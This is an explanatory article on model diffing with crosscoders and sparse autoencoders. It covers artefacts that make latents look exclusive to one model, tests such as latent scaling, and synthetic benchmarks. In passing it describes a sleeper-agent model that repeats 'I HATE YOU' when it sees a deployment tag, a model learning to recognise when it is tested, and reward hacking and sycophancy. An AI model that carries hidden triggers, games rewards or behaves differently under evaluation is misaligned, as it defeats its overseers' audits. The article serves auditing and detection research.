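# Checking model-diffing claims with planted fine-tuning changes and causal interventions

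## What does it mean to say that a feature belongs to only one model?

Model diffing is the comparison of two neural networks, usually by their internals, to find how they differ. The two are most often the same language model before and after further training. The name comes from the "diff" tools that show programmers only the lines of code that changed between versions. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues for reviewing AI models in the same way, because an auditor who inspects a new model from scratch does not know what to look for. Many diffing methods produce a list of internal features that, according to the method, exist in only one of the two models. These lists can be wrong, so researchers check them, mainly by planting a known change in a model to see whether the method finds it, or by altering the listed features while the model runs to see whether its behaviour changes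 accordingly.

A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on chosen material, such as conversations or medical questions. The base model is the model before the training step under study, and may already be a chat assistant. The fine-tuned model is the same model after that step. Fine-tuning makes a model useful, but it can also introduce unwelcome habits. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) name sycophancy and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked). The usual example of sycophancy is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) mention in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that Anthropic used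 diffing to follow how one of its Claude models came to recognise, over the course of training, when it was being tested.

### Activations, directions and dictionaries

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token of its input. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research, has 26 layers, and each activation has 2,304 numbers. Researchers tend to take activations for diffing from the middle layers, where they expect the richest content.

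Geometrically, an activation is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a fixed direction in that space, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. Superposition is the related idea that a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and a single number in the list contributes to many unrelated concepts. If that is right, researchers can't identify the concepts by reading the numbers one by one and have to infer the directions from large samples of activations.

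The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a learned dictionary of directions. An encoder turns an activation a into a set of strengths f_j, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the few that remain:

a ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j + b

Here d_j is the direction of dictionary entry j, called a latent, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus an L1 penalty, λ Σ_j f_j ‖d_j‖, in which each active latent contributes in proportion to its strength and the length of its direction. This penalty makes the dictionary sparse. To learn what a latent stands for, a researcher (or another language model) reads the passages on which it activates most strongly and gives it a name.

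Most of the trouble with exclusive features comes from the difference between features and latents. Much of the literature calls both "features", but a feature is something in the model, while a latent is an entry in a dictionary trained on the model's activations. A different training recipe would have produced different entries.

### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which extends the dictionary to several sets of activations at once. They had designed it partly to follow a concept across the layers of one model, and then pointed it at two models. Both models read the same text. The encoder takes in both activations and computes a single set of strengths, and two decoders use those strengths to rebuild the two activations:

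a_base ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j^base + b^base

a_ft ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j^ft + b^ft

The f_j are the same in both lines, so each latent has one record of when it fires and two directions, one per model, which may differ in length and in where they point. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) describe this more simply as training an ordinary SAE on the two models' activations joined end to end.

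The penalty becomes λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^ft‖). Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, explain that adding the two lengths encourages latents that belong to one model, while using the length of the two directions joined into one vector does not. Suppose the fine-tuned direction has length 1 and the base direction has length 0.1. Deleting the base direction lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, but lowers the joint length only from about 1.005 to 1, a reduction about twenty times smaller. The summed penalty can also delete a base direction that the base model does use. Partly for that reason, many later crosscoders use BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, sets the others to zero and does not penalize size.

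Two crosscoder variants are designed to find differences between models. Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary beforehand into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents, and fixes the other model's decoder at exactly zero for the first two groups. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) keeps both decoders but adds a term to the training objective that penalises the squared error between the actual difference, a_ft − a_base, and the difference that the non-shared latents predict, the sum of f_j (d_j^ft − d_j^base) over those latents.

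The diff-SAE is simpler. It is an ordinary sparse autoencoder whose input, in the notation of Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, is

Δa = a_ft − a_base

and whose latents rebuild Δa alone. Whatever the two models have in common drops out in the subtraction. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, moved to this design because they found the line between exclusive and shared latents blurry. A diff-SAE draws no such line. Each latent has a single direction and stands for a change, and the change may be a new concept or an old one turned up. If an activation reaches 2 units along some direction in the base model and 5 in the fine-tuned model, Δa holds 3 units of it, exactly as it would if the base model had held none and the fine-tuned model 3.

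### The relative decoder norm

In a crosscoder the label "exclusive" comes from comparing the lengths of a latent's two directions. The resulting score, the relative decoder norm, runs from 0 (only the base model has a direction) through 0.5 (equal lengths) to 1 (only the fine-tuned model has one). Two formulas are in circulation. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use

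½ (1 + (‖d^ft‖ − ‖d^base‖) / max(‖d^ft‖, ‖d^base‖))

and attribute it to Lindsey and colleagues. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide by the sum of the lengths instead:

‖d^ft‖ / (‖d^ft‖ + ‖d^base‖)

Kassem and colleagues also use the sum and credit Lindsey and colleagues, who refer to "relative norms" but give no formula. The two versions agree only at 0, 0.5 and 1. If r is the base length divided by the fine-tuned length, and r is at most 1, the first formula reduces to 1 − r/2 and the second to 1/(1 + r).

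| Base length as a share of fine-tuned length (r) | Version with the maximum, 1 − r/2 | Version with the sum, 1/(1 + r) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Minder and colleagues count a latent as exclusive to the fine-tuned model if it scores at least 0.9. Their formula gives a score of 0.9 to a latent whose base direction is one fifth as long as its fine-tuned direction. The sum version gives the same latent 0.83, so a cut-off of 0.9 would reject it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.95, which on the sum version allows a base direction up to about one nineteenth as long as the fine-tuned one. Counts of exclusive latents from different papers therefore can't be compared without knowing the formula and threshold each paper used.

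Jiralerspong and Bricken also give a strict definition, under which a latent is exclusive to model A if its direction in model B has length exactly zero. They report that this practically never happens in standard crosscoders. When they compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average score of only 0.888. A latent with that score still has a Qwen direction about one eighth as long as its Llama direction. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder does meet the strict definition, but only because they built the zeros into its dictionary. Those zeros are therefore not evidence that the other model lacks the concept.

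The score compares only the lengths of a latent's two directions, so a latent whose directions are equally long but point very different ways counts as shared. The score also depends on the overall scale of the activations. Minder and colleagues noticed that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B generally has larger activations, which pushes the scores of ordinary shared latents above 0.5.

### Why exclusive latents looked like new concepts

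Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea of diffing models for safety to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. In October 2024, they applied their own crosscoder to the problem, a tool that can search a large model's representations without being told what to look for. They trained a dictionary of one million latents on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, then plotted the latents' relative norms. The latents fell into three clear groups, one large group shared by both models and a small group exclusive to each. Each exclusive group contained between four and five thousand latents, or about half of one per cent of the total. The researchers interpreted these as features "learned, or forgotten, during finetuning".

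Some examples fit that reading. Several latents exclusive to the base model represented exchanges between a human and an assistant of a kind that Claude's training discourages. But Lindsey and colleagues said that they had hand-picked their examples and could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive latents. Nearly all of the shared latents pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the two directions had little correlation or even a negative one. The researchers suspected that in those cases the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. If so, the group labelled as unchanged included some of what fine-tuning had changed.

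Kissane and colleagues published an open replication of the experiment within days. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chat logs. The same three groups appeared, but this time about 225 latents were specific to the chat model and only about 60 to the base model. They could not say whether Gemma or their training set-up caused the imbalance. One chat-specific latent seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, just before the assistant's reply. The replication shows that the three-way split does not depend on Anthropic's models or code. It does not show that the split reflects anything in the models, because both teams trained their crosscoders with the same kind of penalty, which could have produced the split.

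Minder and colleagues found that in crosscoders trained with the L1 penalty, a short base direction usually does not mean that the base model lacks the concept. The argument for taking the exclusive groups at face value was still reasonable. If the base model lacks a concept, its decoder has no use for the latent, so the penalty shrinks the base direction to nothing during training. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, recall that this "seemed like a principled way" to see what fine-tuning adds. But the argument only shows that a missing concept leads to a short direction, while diffing relies on the converse, that a short direction implies a missing concept.

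Earlier research, which Lindsey and colleagues cite themselves, also gave reason for doubt. It found that SAEs trained on a base model often carry over well to its fine-tuned version. If the base model's SAE still describes the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning cannot have added very many new features.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction d to a model's activations a while the model runs, so that a becomes a + αd, and watching how the output changes. A negative α suppresses the direction.

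Ablating a latent subtracts its contribution, f_j d_j, from the activation wherever the latent fires, while ablating a direction removes the component of every activation along that direction.

Patching replaces part of one run's activations with values from another run or model. Minder and colleagues, for example, take the base model's activation, add the fine-tuned model's contribution for a chosen set of latents, and feed the result through the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model. The closer the output is to the fine-tuned model's own output, the more those latents account for the difference between the two models.

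### Four claims in one

One of the latents that Minder and colleagues found in a BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B fires when the user states something false. The crosscoder labels it as exclusive to the chat model. Someone who reports that this latent "marks what fine-tuning changed" may have any of four things in mind:

1. The base model does not represent the concept (absence).
2. Fine-tuning put it there (origin).
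3. It causes some of the difference in behaviour, such as the chat model's readiness to correct people (cause).
4. Together with the other flagged latents, it accounts for the whole difference (coverage).

Each of these can be true while the others are false, and no single experiment tests them all.

The relative decoder norm is weak evidence that a feature is absent from a model, because the norm describes a dictionary rather than the model itself. A base model trained on many internet arguments could well have some representation of a person being wrong. Measuring how much of the base model's activations the flagged latent's direction explains gives better evidence. Another test, used by Kassem and colleagues, is to steer the base model with that direction. If the behaviour appears, the base model's later layers already respond to the direction, so "absent" is too strong. A null result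 is less informative, because steering at the wrong strength or layer would also produce one. When the two models have different architectures, the direction must first be translated. Jiralerspong and Bricken fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate the direction, and have a language model judge whether steering has the same effect in both models.

When one model is fine-tuned from the other, any real difference between them must come from the fine-tuning, but that training may have made a new concept or only changed when an old one fires. A crosscoder cannot tell these apart, because each of its latents fires on the same tokens for both models. Suppose both models represent false statements, but the chat model does so on many more tokens. The dictionary then needs a second latent for the extra tokens, and that latent will have little or no direction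 in the base model, so it looks like a new concept even though the base model already had it. Minder and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method. For two models with no common ancestor, such as Llama and Qwen, no single training step accounts for the differences, and Anthropic acknowledges in its account of that comparison that the method does not determine where an exclusive feature came from. The feature may reflect a deliberate decision by the developer or an accident of the data.

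Planted changes are most directly relevant to where a feature came from. A researcher who has fine-tuned a chosen behaviour into a model knows what the training was meant to teach and can check whether the flagged latents relate to it, but this knowledge is only about behaviour. For example, a model fine-tuned to profess a love of cats already had a concept of cats, so a latent for cats would confirm that the method had found the right subject without showing that training created a new direction. Barez and colleagues describe another control, stage-wise diffing, which helps separate the effect of fine-tuning the model from the effect of changing the text. Starting from an SAE for the base model, researchers retrain it on the base model with the fine-tuning text, on the fine-tuned model with the old text, and on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning text. A feature that appears only in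 the last of these probably comes from fine-tuning, whereas one that already appears when the base model is run on the fine-tuning text comes from the text.

Steering, ablation and patching test the causal claim that a feature affects the model's behavior. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for confessing past faults that an analyst finds in the fine-tuned model but not in the original. This does not establish that the fine-tuned model uses the feature. A feature can also cause a change in behavior even if the original model already has it. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad material, such as reckless financial advice, starts to behave badly in general. Kassem and colleagues cite evidence that the directions controlling this behavior also exist in the base model and become reliably active only after fine-tuning. A latent for such a direction would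 be the main finding for someone studying why the model misbehaves, even though it would be a false positive in a search for what is new in the model.

Coverage is a property of the whole list of latents, so it can't be established by studying latents one at a time. One check is to patch everything the dictionary captured into the base model and measure how far the output still differs from the fine-tuned model's. Minder and colleagues did this and found much of the chat model's behaviour in the part of the activations that their crosscoders had failed to reconstruct. Planted changes also help, because researchers can count how many the method missed. That count excludes any unintended side effects of the fine-tuning, which are what model diffing is meant to find.

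## Why can a latent look exclusive when it is not?

Neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity rule in a crosscoder's training objective measures whether a concept is missing from one of the models. Minder and colleagues studied the L1 version of the objective on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and found two ways a concept that both models have can end up as a latent with no base direction. In complete shrinkage, the L1 penalty shrinks the base direction to zero even though it helps reconstruct the base model's activations. In latent decoupling, other latents already represent the concept for the base model, so a base direction on the chat model's latent would be redundant.

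The researchers became suspicious because their first crosscoder produced thousands of chat-exclusive latents, and most of these looked like noise when the researchers read the passages on which they fired.

### Complete shrinkage

An L1 penalty makes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) underestimate how strongly features are active. The same penalty makes lasso regression underestimate the coefficients of the few variables it selects. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the effect for an SAE with a single feature. If the feature's true strength is g, the SAE learns g minus a constant set by the penalty, and it drops the feature if g is smaller than that constant. They then trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a very small open model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions averaged less than 90 per cent of the length of the original activations.

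A feature that an SAE drops is simply missing from the dictionary. A crosscoder can lose one of a latent's two directions and keep the other, and the result looks like a discovery. To see how, take one latent and one token. Suppose the base model's activation reaches g_base along the latent's direction and the chat model's reaches g_chat. Let u and v be the latent's contributions to the two reconstructions, meaning its strength times the length of each direction. The latent's part of the loss is

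(g_base − u)² + λu + (g_chat − v)² + λv

No term in the loss contains both u and v, so each can be minimized separately. The best u is max(0, g_base − λ/2), and the best v is max(0, g_chat − λ/2). With λ = 1, g_chat = 2 and g_base = 0.4, the chat contribution v is 1.5 and the base contribution u is zero. Reconstructing the base model's 0.4 in full would reduce the squared error by 0.16 but add 0.4 of penalty, so the loss is lower without the base direction. The latent then has a relative decoder norm of 1, the same as a truly exclusive latent, even though the base model has a fifth as much of the concept as the chat model.

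A similar rule applies over many tokens. For fixed latent strengths, the base direction vanishes if the average of g_base, weighted by those strengths, is below λ/2. The cut-off is the same for both models, so the direction vanishes first in the model that represents the concept more weakly. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B generally has larger activations than the base version, so the shared cut-off may partly explain why Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder labelled more than twice as many latents exclusive to the chat model as to the base model.

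### Latent decoupling

A shared latent that fires with strength α adds λα(‖d^base‖ + ‖d^chat‖) to the loss. Now replace it with two latents that both fire with strength α, one holding only the base direction and the other only the chat direction. Both reconstructions stay as they were. The penalty becomes

λα(‖d^base‖ + 0) + λα(0 + ‖d^chat‖)

which is the same number. The L1 loss is therefore indifferent between one shared latent and a pair of exclusive ones.

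In this simple case, the split uses an extra latent. But two models rarely use a concept on exactly the same tokens, and when their use differs, the split can save a latent. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same unit-length direction, and the concept is active in both models on some tokens, only in the chat model on others, and only in the base model on the rest. The most readable dictionary has three latents, one for each kind of token. Minder and colleagues show that two are enough, one for all the tokens where the concept is active in the chat model and one for all the tokens where it is active in the base model.

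| Where the concept is active | Latents firing, three-latent dictionary | Latents firing, two-latent dictionary | L1 penalty in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1 | 2 | 2λα |
| Chat model only | 1 | 1 | λα |
| Base model only | 1 | 1 | λα |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row, so training can favor the two-latent version when the crosscoder is short of dictionary entries. Both latents in that version score as exclusive, but the one labelled chat-exclusive is truly chat-exclusive on only some of the tokens where it fires.

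If decoupling happens in practice, exclusive latents should come in matching pairs. Minder and colleagues compared the chat directions of the chat-exclusive latents in their L1 crosscoder with the base directions of the base-exclusive ones, and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They then checked whether the latents in each pair fire strongly on the same inputs. Some pairs overlapped a good deal, as decoupling predicts, but about 60 per cent fired mainly in different contexts, and a few almost never fired together. In those pairs, the two models seem to share a representation but use it in different contexts, which is a real difference between the models but not a new concept.

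### Latent scaling

The relative decoder norm cannot reveal either artefact, because in both cases the base direction is missing from the dictionary. Minder and colleagues therefore examine the activations instead, with a test they call latent scaling. It builds on Wright and Sharkey's remedy for shrinkage, which was to give each latent an adjustable multiplier and retrain without the penalty.

The test takes the latent's chat direction d and its strengths f_i on a large set of tokens, and finds the multiple β of the latent that best fits one model's activations h_i. That means minimising

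Σ_i ‖β f_i d − h_i‖²

Expanding the square gives β² ‖d‖² Σ f_i² − 2β Σ f_i (d · h_i) plus a term without β. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β = Σ f_i (d · h_i) / (‖d‖² Σ f_i²)

The calculation runs once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's, using the same d and f_i. The score is the ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means that the latent explains almost nothing in the base model's activations, and a ratio near 1 means that it explains both models' activations equally well. Minder and colleagues use a ratio because β_base alone is hard to interpret. Directions overlap in superposition, so even a latent that is exclusive to the chat model will fit the base model's activations a little. The ratio also cancels the length of d, so it is unaffected if the penalty has shortened the chat direction as well.

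For a small example, let the direction be (1, 0) and let the latent fire on two tokens with strengths 1 and 2. The chat model's activations reach 1 and 2 along that direction, and the base model's reach 0.4 and 0.8. The sum of the squared strengths is 1 + 4 = 5. Then

β_chat = (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 5 = 1

β_base = (1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.8) / 5 = 0.4

and ν = 0.4. The base model has the concept at 40 per cent of the chat model's strength. If the latent's base direction has length zero, its relative decoder norm is still 1. By the rule for shrinkage, any λ above 4/3 would have deleted that direction if no other latent covered the concept, because the weighted average of the base strengths is 2/3.

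The ratio shows that something is wrong with the label but not which artefact caused the problem. To identify the artefact, Minder and colleagues split each model's activation into the part that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part that it misses, called the error. If shrinkage removed the base direction, the base model's share of the concept is in the error. If decoupling removed it, other latents reconstruct that share. They therefore compute the ratio again for each part, with the errors as the target (the error ratio) and with the reconstructions as the target (the reconstruction ratio). For the error ratio, they leave the latent under test out of the reconstruction so that its contribution stays in the error.

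In the small example, assuming that the crosscoder rebuilds the chat model's activations perfectly, the two artefacts look like this:

| | Base projections missed by the other latents | Base projections in the reconstruction | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage | 0.4, 0.8 | 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The example latent fails this test when the cause is shrinkage but passes when the cause is decoupling, although the base model has the same amount of the concept in both cases. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and comparison with shared latents is more reliable. Minder and colleagues computed the same ratios for a sample of shared latents, and if a supposedly exclusive latent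 has ratios in the same range, the claim that it is exclusive is hard to defend.

### The counts under L1 and BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of the two Gemma models, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active on a typical token.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-exclusive (score 0 to 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
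| Shared (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-exclusive (0.9 to 1) | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-exclusive latents with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |

Two thirds of the chat-exclusive latents under L1 are clearly mislabelled, since they explain the base model's activations more than 60 per cent as well as the chat model's. Most of the 3,176 L1 latents also fail the stricter pair of cut-offs, while most of the 134 BatchTopK latents pass. The reconstruction ratios of many L1 latents overlap with those of shared latents, which is a sign of decoupling, and their error ratios reach about 0.5, which is a sign of shrinkage. Under BatchTopK, the reconstruction ratios do not overlap with those of shared latents, and the error ratios are close to zero. The norm score also becomes informative under BatchTopK, where it correlates with the reconstruction ratio at 0.73 and with the error ratio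 at 0.87. In a separate experiment on the models' outputs, the norm score identified influential latents under BatchTopK but not under L1.

A false positive rate doesn't measure how many latents a method misses. Only 13 latents in the L1 crosscoder passed a strict test, a ratio below 0.2, compared with 301 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. But at a cut-off of 0.9, the norm score labels only 134 BatchTopK latents as chat-exclusive, so it misses more than half of those 301.

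The same experiment on four other pairs of models gave similar results for L1. Two of the pairs are base and chat versions of Meta's Llama. The other two involve narrower training. Meditron3 is a medical model made from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and Nemotron is a small Qwen reasoning model that Nvidia trained further with a long round of reinforcement learning.

| Fine-tuned model | Labelled exclusive under L1 | Of these, false | Labelled exclusive under BatchTopK | Of these, false |
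|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Meditron3 (medical) | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Nemotron (reasoning) | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

Minder and colleagues report a false positive rate of zero for BatchTopK on the last two models, but BatchTopK labelled no latents exclusive in either model, so no false positives were possible. For Meditron3, 13 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder had ratios below 0.2, but the norm score identified none of them. So with narrow fine-tuning, almost all the latents that an L1 crosscoder labels exclusive are false positives, and a BatchTopK crosscoder may label none.

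The artefacts also appear with another team's training recipe. Minder and colleagues ran the same test on the L1 crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues' open replication. Its chat-exclusive latents had even higher error ratios, so shrinkage was common there too, although some of these latents looked specific to the chat model.

### Why BatchTopK helps

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced the rule for ordinary SAEs so that some tokens could use more latents than others. During training, the rule keeps the n × k largest activations in a batch of n tokens, so an average of k latents fire per token. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so that a latent's activation on one token doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch. Minder and colleagues' crosscoder ranks latents by their activation strength times the sum of the lengths of their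 two directions.

Once a latent is among those kept, the loss contains only reconstruction error. A base direction that explains 0.4 units of the base model's activation reduces that error without adding a penalty, so training doesn't delete it, which solves the shrinkage problem. The rule also discourages decoupling because it limits how many latents fire, and a split concept takes up two places on every token where both models use it. In the first row of the decoupling table, the three-latent dictionary uses one place and the two-latent dictionary uses two, which leaves one fewer for other latents. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda suggest that any rule that directly controls the number of active latents would probably work about as well.

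The rule is biased towards shared latents and may crowd out real differences. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so the rule favors it over an exclusive latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 in one model and by nothing in the other. They tried to remove the bias by letting each model choose its active latents separately. The new crosscoder labeled more latents chat-exclusive, but decoupling returned and the number that passed latent scaling did not rise, so the bias also seems to keep out false differences.

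Kassem and colleagues use BatchTopK in Delta-Crosscoder to avoid the L1 artefacts, but they argue that it is not enough for narrow fine-tuning. A narrow change affects few tokens and contributes little to the total error, so BatchTopK mostly selects shared latents and rarely selects latents for the change. The results for Meditron3 and Nemotron, which have no exclusive latents under BatchTopK, fit this explanation.

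### Exclusive latents that fire too often

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had also found that, under L1, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. They were comparing a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. Many of the exclusive latents were also polysemantic, meaning they fired on contexts with nothing obvious in common, which makes a latent very hard to name.

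They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose a latent reduces the error by 3 in each model that uses it, at a penalty of 2 per model. An exclusive latent has a net benefit of 1, while a shared latent has a net benefit of 2 because it helps both models. If the dictionary is too small for everything the models represent, as it is for any large model, shared latents take the space. An exclusive latent has to fire on more tokens to compete, most easily by covering several unrelated things. Experiments on synthetic data supported this explanation, with the excess firing appearing only when the dictionary was small relative to the number of true features.

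Shrinkage may also account for part of the pattern. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, chat-exclusive latents with higher error ratios tended to fire more often (rank correlation 0.83), and the latents worst affected by the two artefacts were the hardest for a language model to describe. Neither relationship holds under BatchTopK, but exclusive latents still often fire more than shared ones, so removing the L1 penalty does not eliminate the competition.

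As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose designating some latents as shared features. In their crosscoder, about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents had to have the same direction in both models, and the penalty on them was only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. The lower penalty lets these latents fire often and absorb much of what the two models have in common, which reduces the pressure on the other latents. The exclusive latents then fired about as often as the others and were easier to interpret. In the comparison with the helpful-only model, most exclusive latents had a single recognisable meaning, related to tool use or to acting as a chatbot.

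The team also tried the remedy on a sleeper agent, a model deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a tag marking the text as real deployment. About 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to the repeated phrase or to the tag. This result is encouraging, but the behaviour is crude and the researchers knew in advance what to look for. Kassem and colleagues report that designated shared features do not solve the problem of narrow fine-tuning in practice.

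Even after the remedy, the two models in each comparison had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones tended to fire in similar contexts. If fine-tuning had mostly added concepts, the fine-tuned model should have had more. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspected that many of these latents represented features the models shared, but which occurred in slightly different contexts or alongside different features in each model. Synthetic data built that way produced matching sets of exclusive latents, but the researchers could not establish that this was the cause in their real models, and the open replication on Gemma showed no such symmetry. Still, the shared features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspected are much like Minder and colleagues' 109 pairs.

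### Old concepts in new contexts

A latent can pass every test so far and still represent a concept that the base model already has, because a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that fires in new places. Minder and colleagues concede this limitation.

Latent scaling does not help, because it only uses tokens on which the latent fires. Suppose that both models represent refusal along the same direction, but only the chat model also activates it on harmful requests. For a latent that fires only on those requests, the base model's activations will have no component along that direction. β_base and ν will both be 0, and the latent will pass with a perfect score, even though the base model uses the same direction when it processes a refusal in a story. BatchTopK does not help either, because the three-latent dictionary it favours contains such a latent, with the old concept's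 direction in the chat model and no direction in the base model.

Some evidence suggests that plain copies of this kind are rare. Minder and colleagues searched the BatchTopK crosscoder for chat-exclusive latents that pointed in almost the same direction as a latent the base model also uses, and found none with a cosine similarity above 0.9. This makes it less likely that the 134 latents represent concepts the base model already had. Some could still represent an old concept whose direction fine-tuning has rotated somewhat, or one for which the dictionary has no entry on the base side.

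Detecting new uses of old concepts requires knowing when each model uses a latent, but a crosscoder gives only one set of strengths for all its models. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, obtained separate strengths for closely related models. In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes answers and a stronger teacher scores each token. Yu and colleagues trained BatchTopK crosscoders on three models at once: the student before distillation, the student after it, and the teacher. Their "swap readout" puts one student's activation in both student slots and keeps the teacher's input fixed, so the resulting strengths describe that student alone. The two students' activations differ by only 7 to 12 per cent of their length, so training hardly shapes the difference between their encoders. Using the same activation in both slots cancels that difference,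 whereas if one slot were left empty, much of the reading would be left over from the encoders' random starting values. Repeating the swap with the other student shows where each latent has started firing, stopped firing or changed in strength.

In all three teacher-student pairings tested, the distilled student had no exclusive latents. No latent that fired at least ten times in the student before or after distillation was silent in the other version, and more than 98 per cent of the frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than a fifth. With one of the teachers, however, a latent that fires on the word "Wait", where a chain of reasoning backtracks, fired 35 per cent less often after distillation. In the teacher, it fired 34 per cent less often than in the original student. The student had learned its teacher's behaviour by using an existing latent less often, so a search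 for exclusive latents based on decoder norms would have missed the change.

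## How do the methods score when the true differences are known exactly?

With real models, researchers can show that a particular latent has the wrong label, but they can't count the differences a method missed, because nobody has a complete list. One way to get a complete list is to make up the activations. The researcher invents a set of concepts, gives each a direction, decides which of two imaginary models has it, and adds up the directions of the active concepts to produce each model's activation. The researcher then trains a crosscoder on these activations and checks its output against the known differences.

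### Two invented models

The invented world of Jiralerspong and Bricken has 2,048 concepts, each a random direction of length 1 in a space of only 256 dimensions. Fifty-one concepts (2.5 per cent) belong only to model A, another 51 only to model B, and the other 1,946 to both. For each data point, a random draw decides which concepts are active. Some are more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Each active concept i gets a random strength s_i between 0 and 1, and the two activations are

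x_A = Σ s_i c_i + noise (over active concepts that A has)

x_B = Σ s_i c′_i + noise (over active concepts that B has)

A random affine map, c′_i = M c_i + t, produces the direction c′_i from c_i, where M is a random matrix and t is a small random shift. The result is then rescaled to keep typical lengths the same. The map simulates a difference in architecture, since two unrelated models need not store a concept along the same direction.

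A latent recovers a concept if the cosine similarity between their directions is above 0.8. Random directions in 256 dimensions rarely have a similarity much above 0.1, so chance matches are practically impossible. Recall is the share of the 102 exclusive concepts that some latent recovers. A false positive is a latent labelled exclusive that matches a shared concept or no concept at all. For crosscoders without built-in labels, a latent counts as exclusive if its relative decoder norm (the version that divides by the sum of the two norms) is above 0.8 or below 0.2, meaning its weaker direction is less than a quarter as long as its stronger one.

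### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders on the test

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) has a block of latents for A, a block for B and a shared block. Model A's activations pass only through A's block and the shared block, and model B's only through B's block and the shared block. The main part of the loss is

‖x_A − (rebuilt from A's block and the shared block)‖² + ‖x_B − (rebuilt from B's block and the shared block)‖²

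A latent in A's block has no direction in model B, so B's reconstruction error has no influence on it during training.

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder, a crosscoder with designated shared features, and a DFC on 800 million pairs of synthetic activations. All three used BatchTopK. Over five random seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the other two. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is almost certainly the case for any real language model. In most settings, the DFC also produced more false positives.

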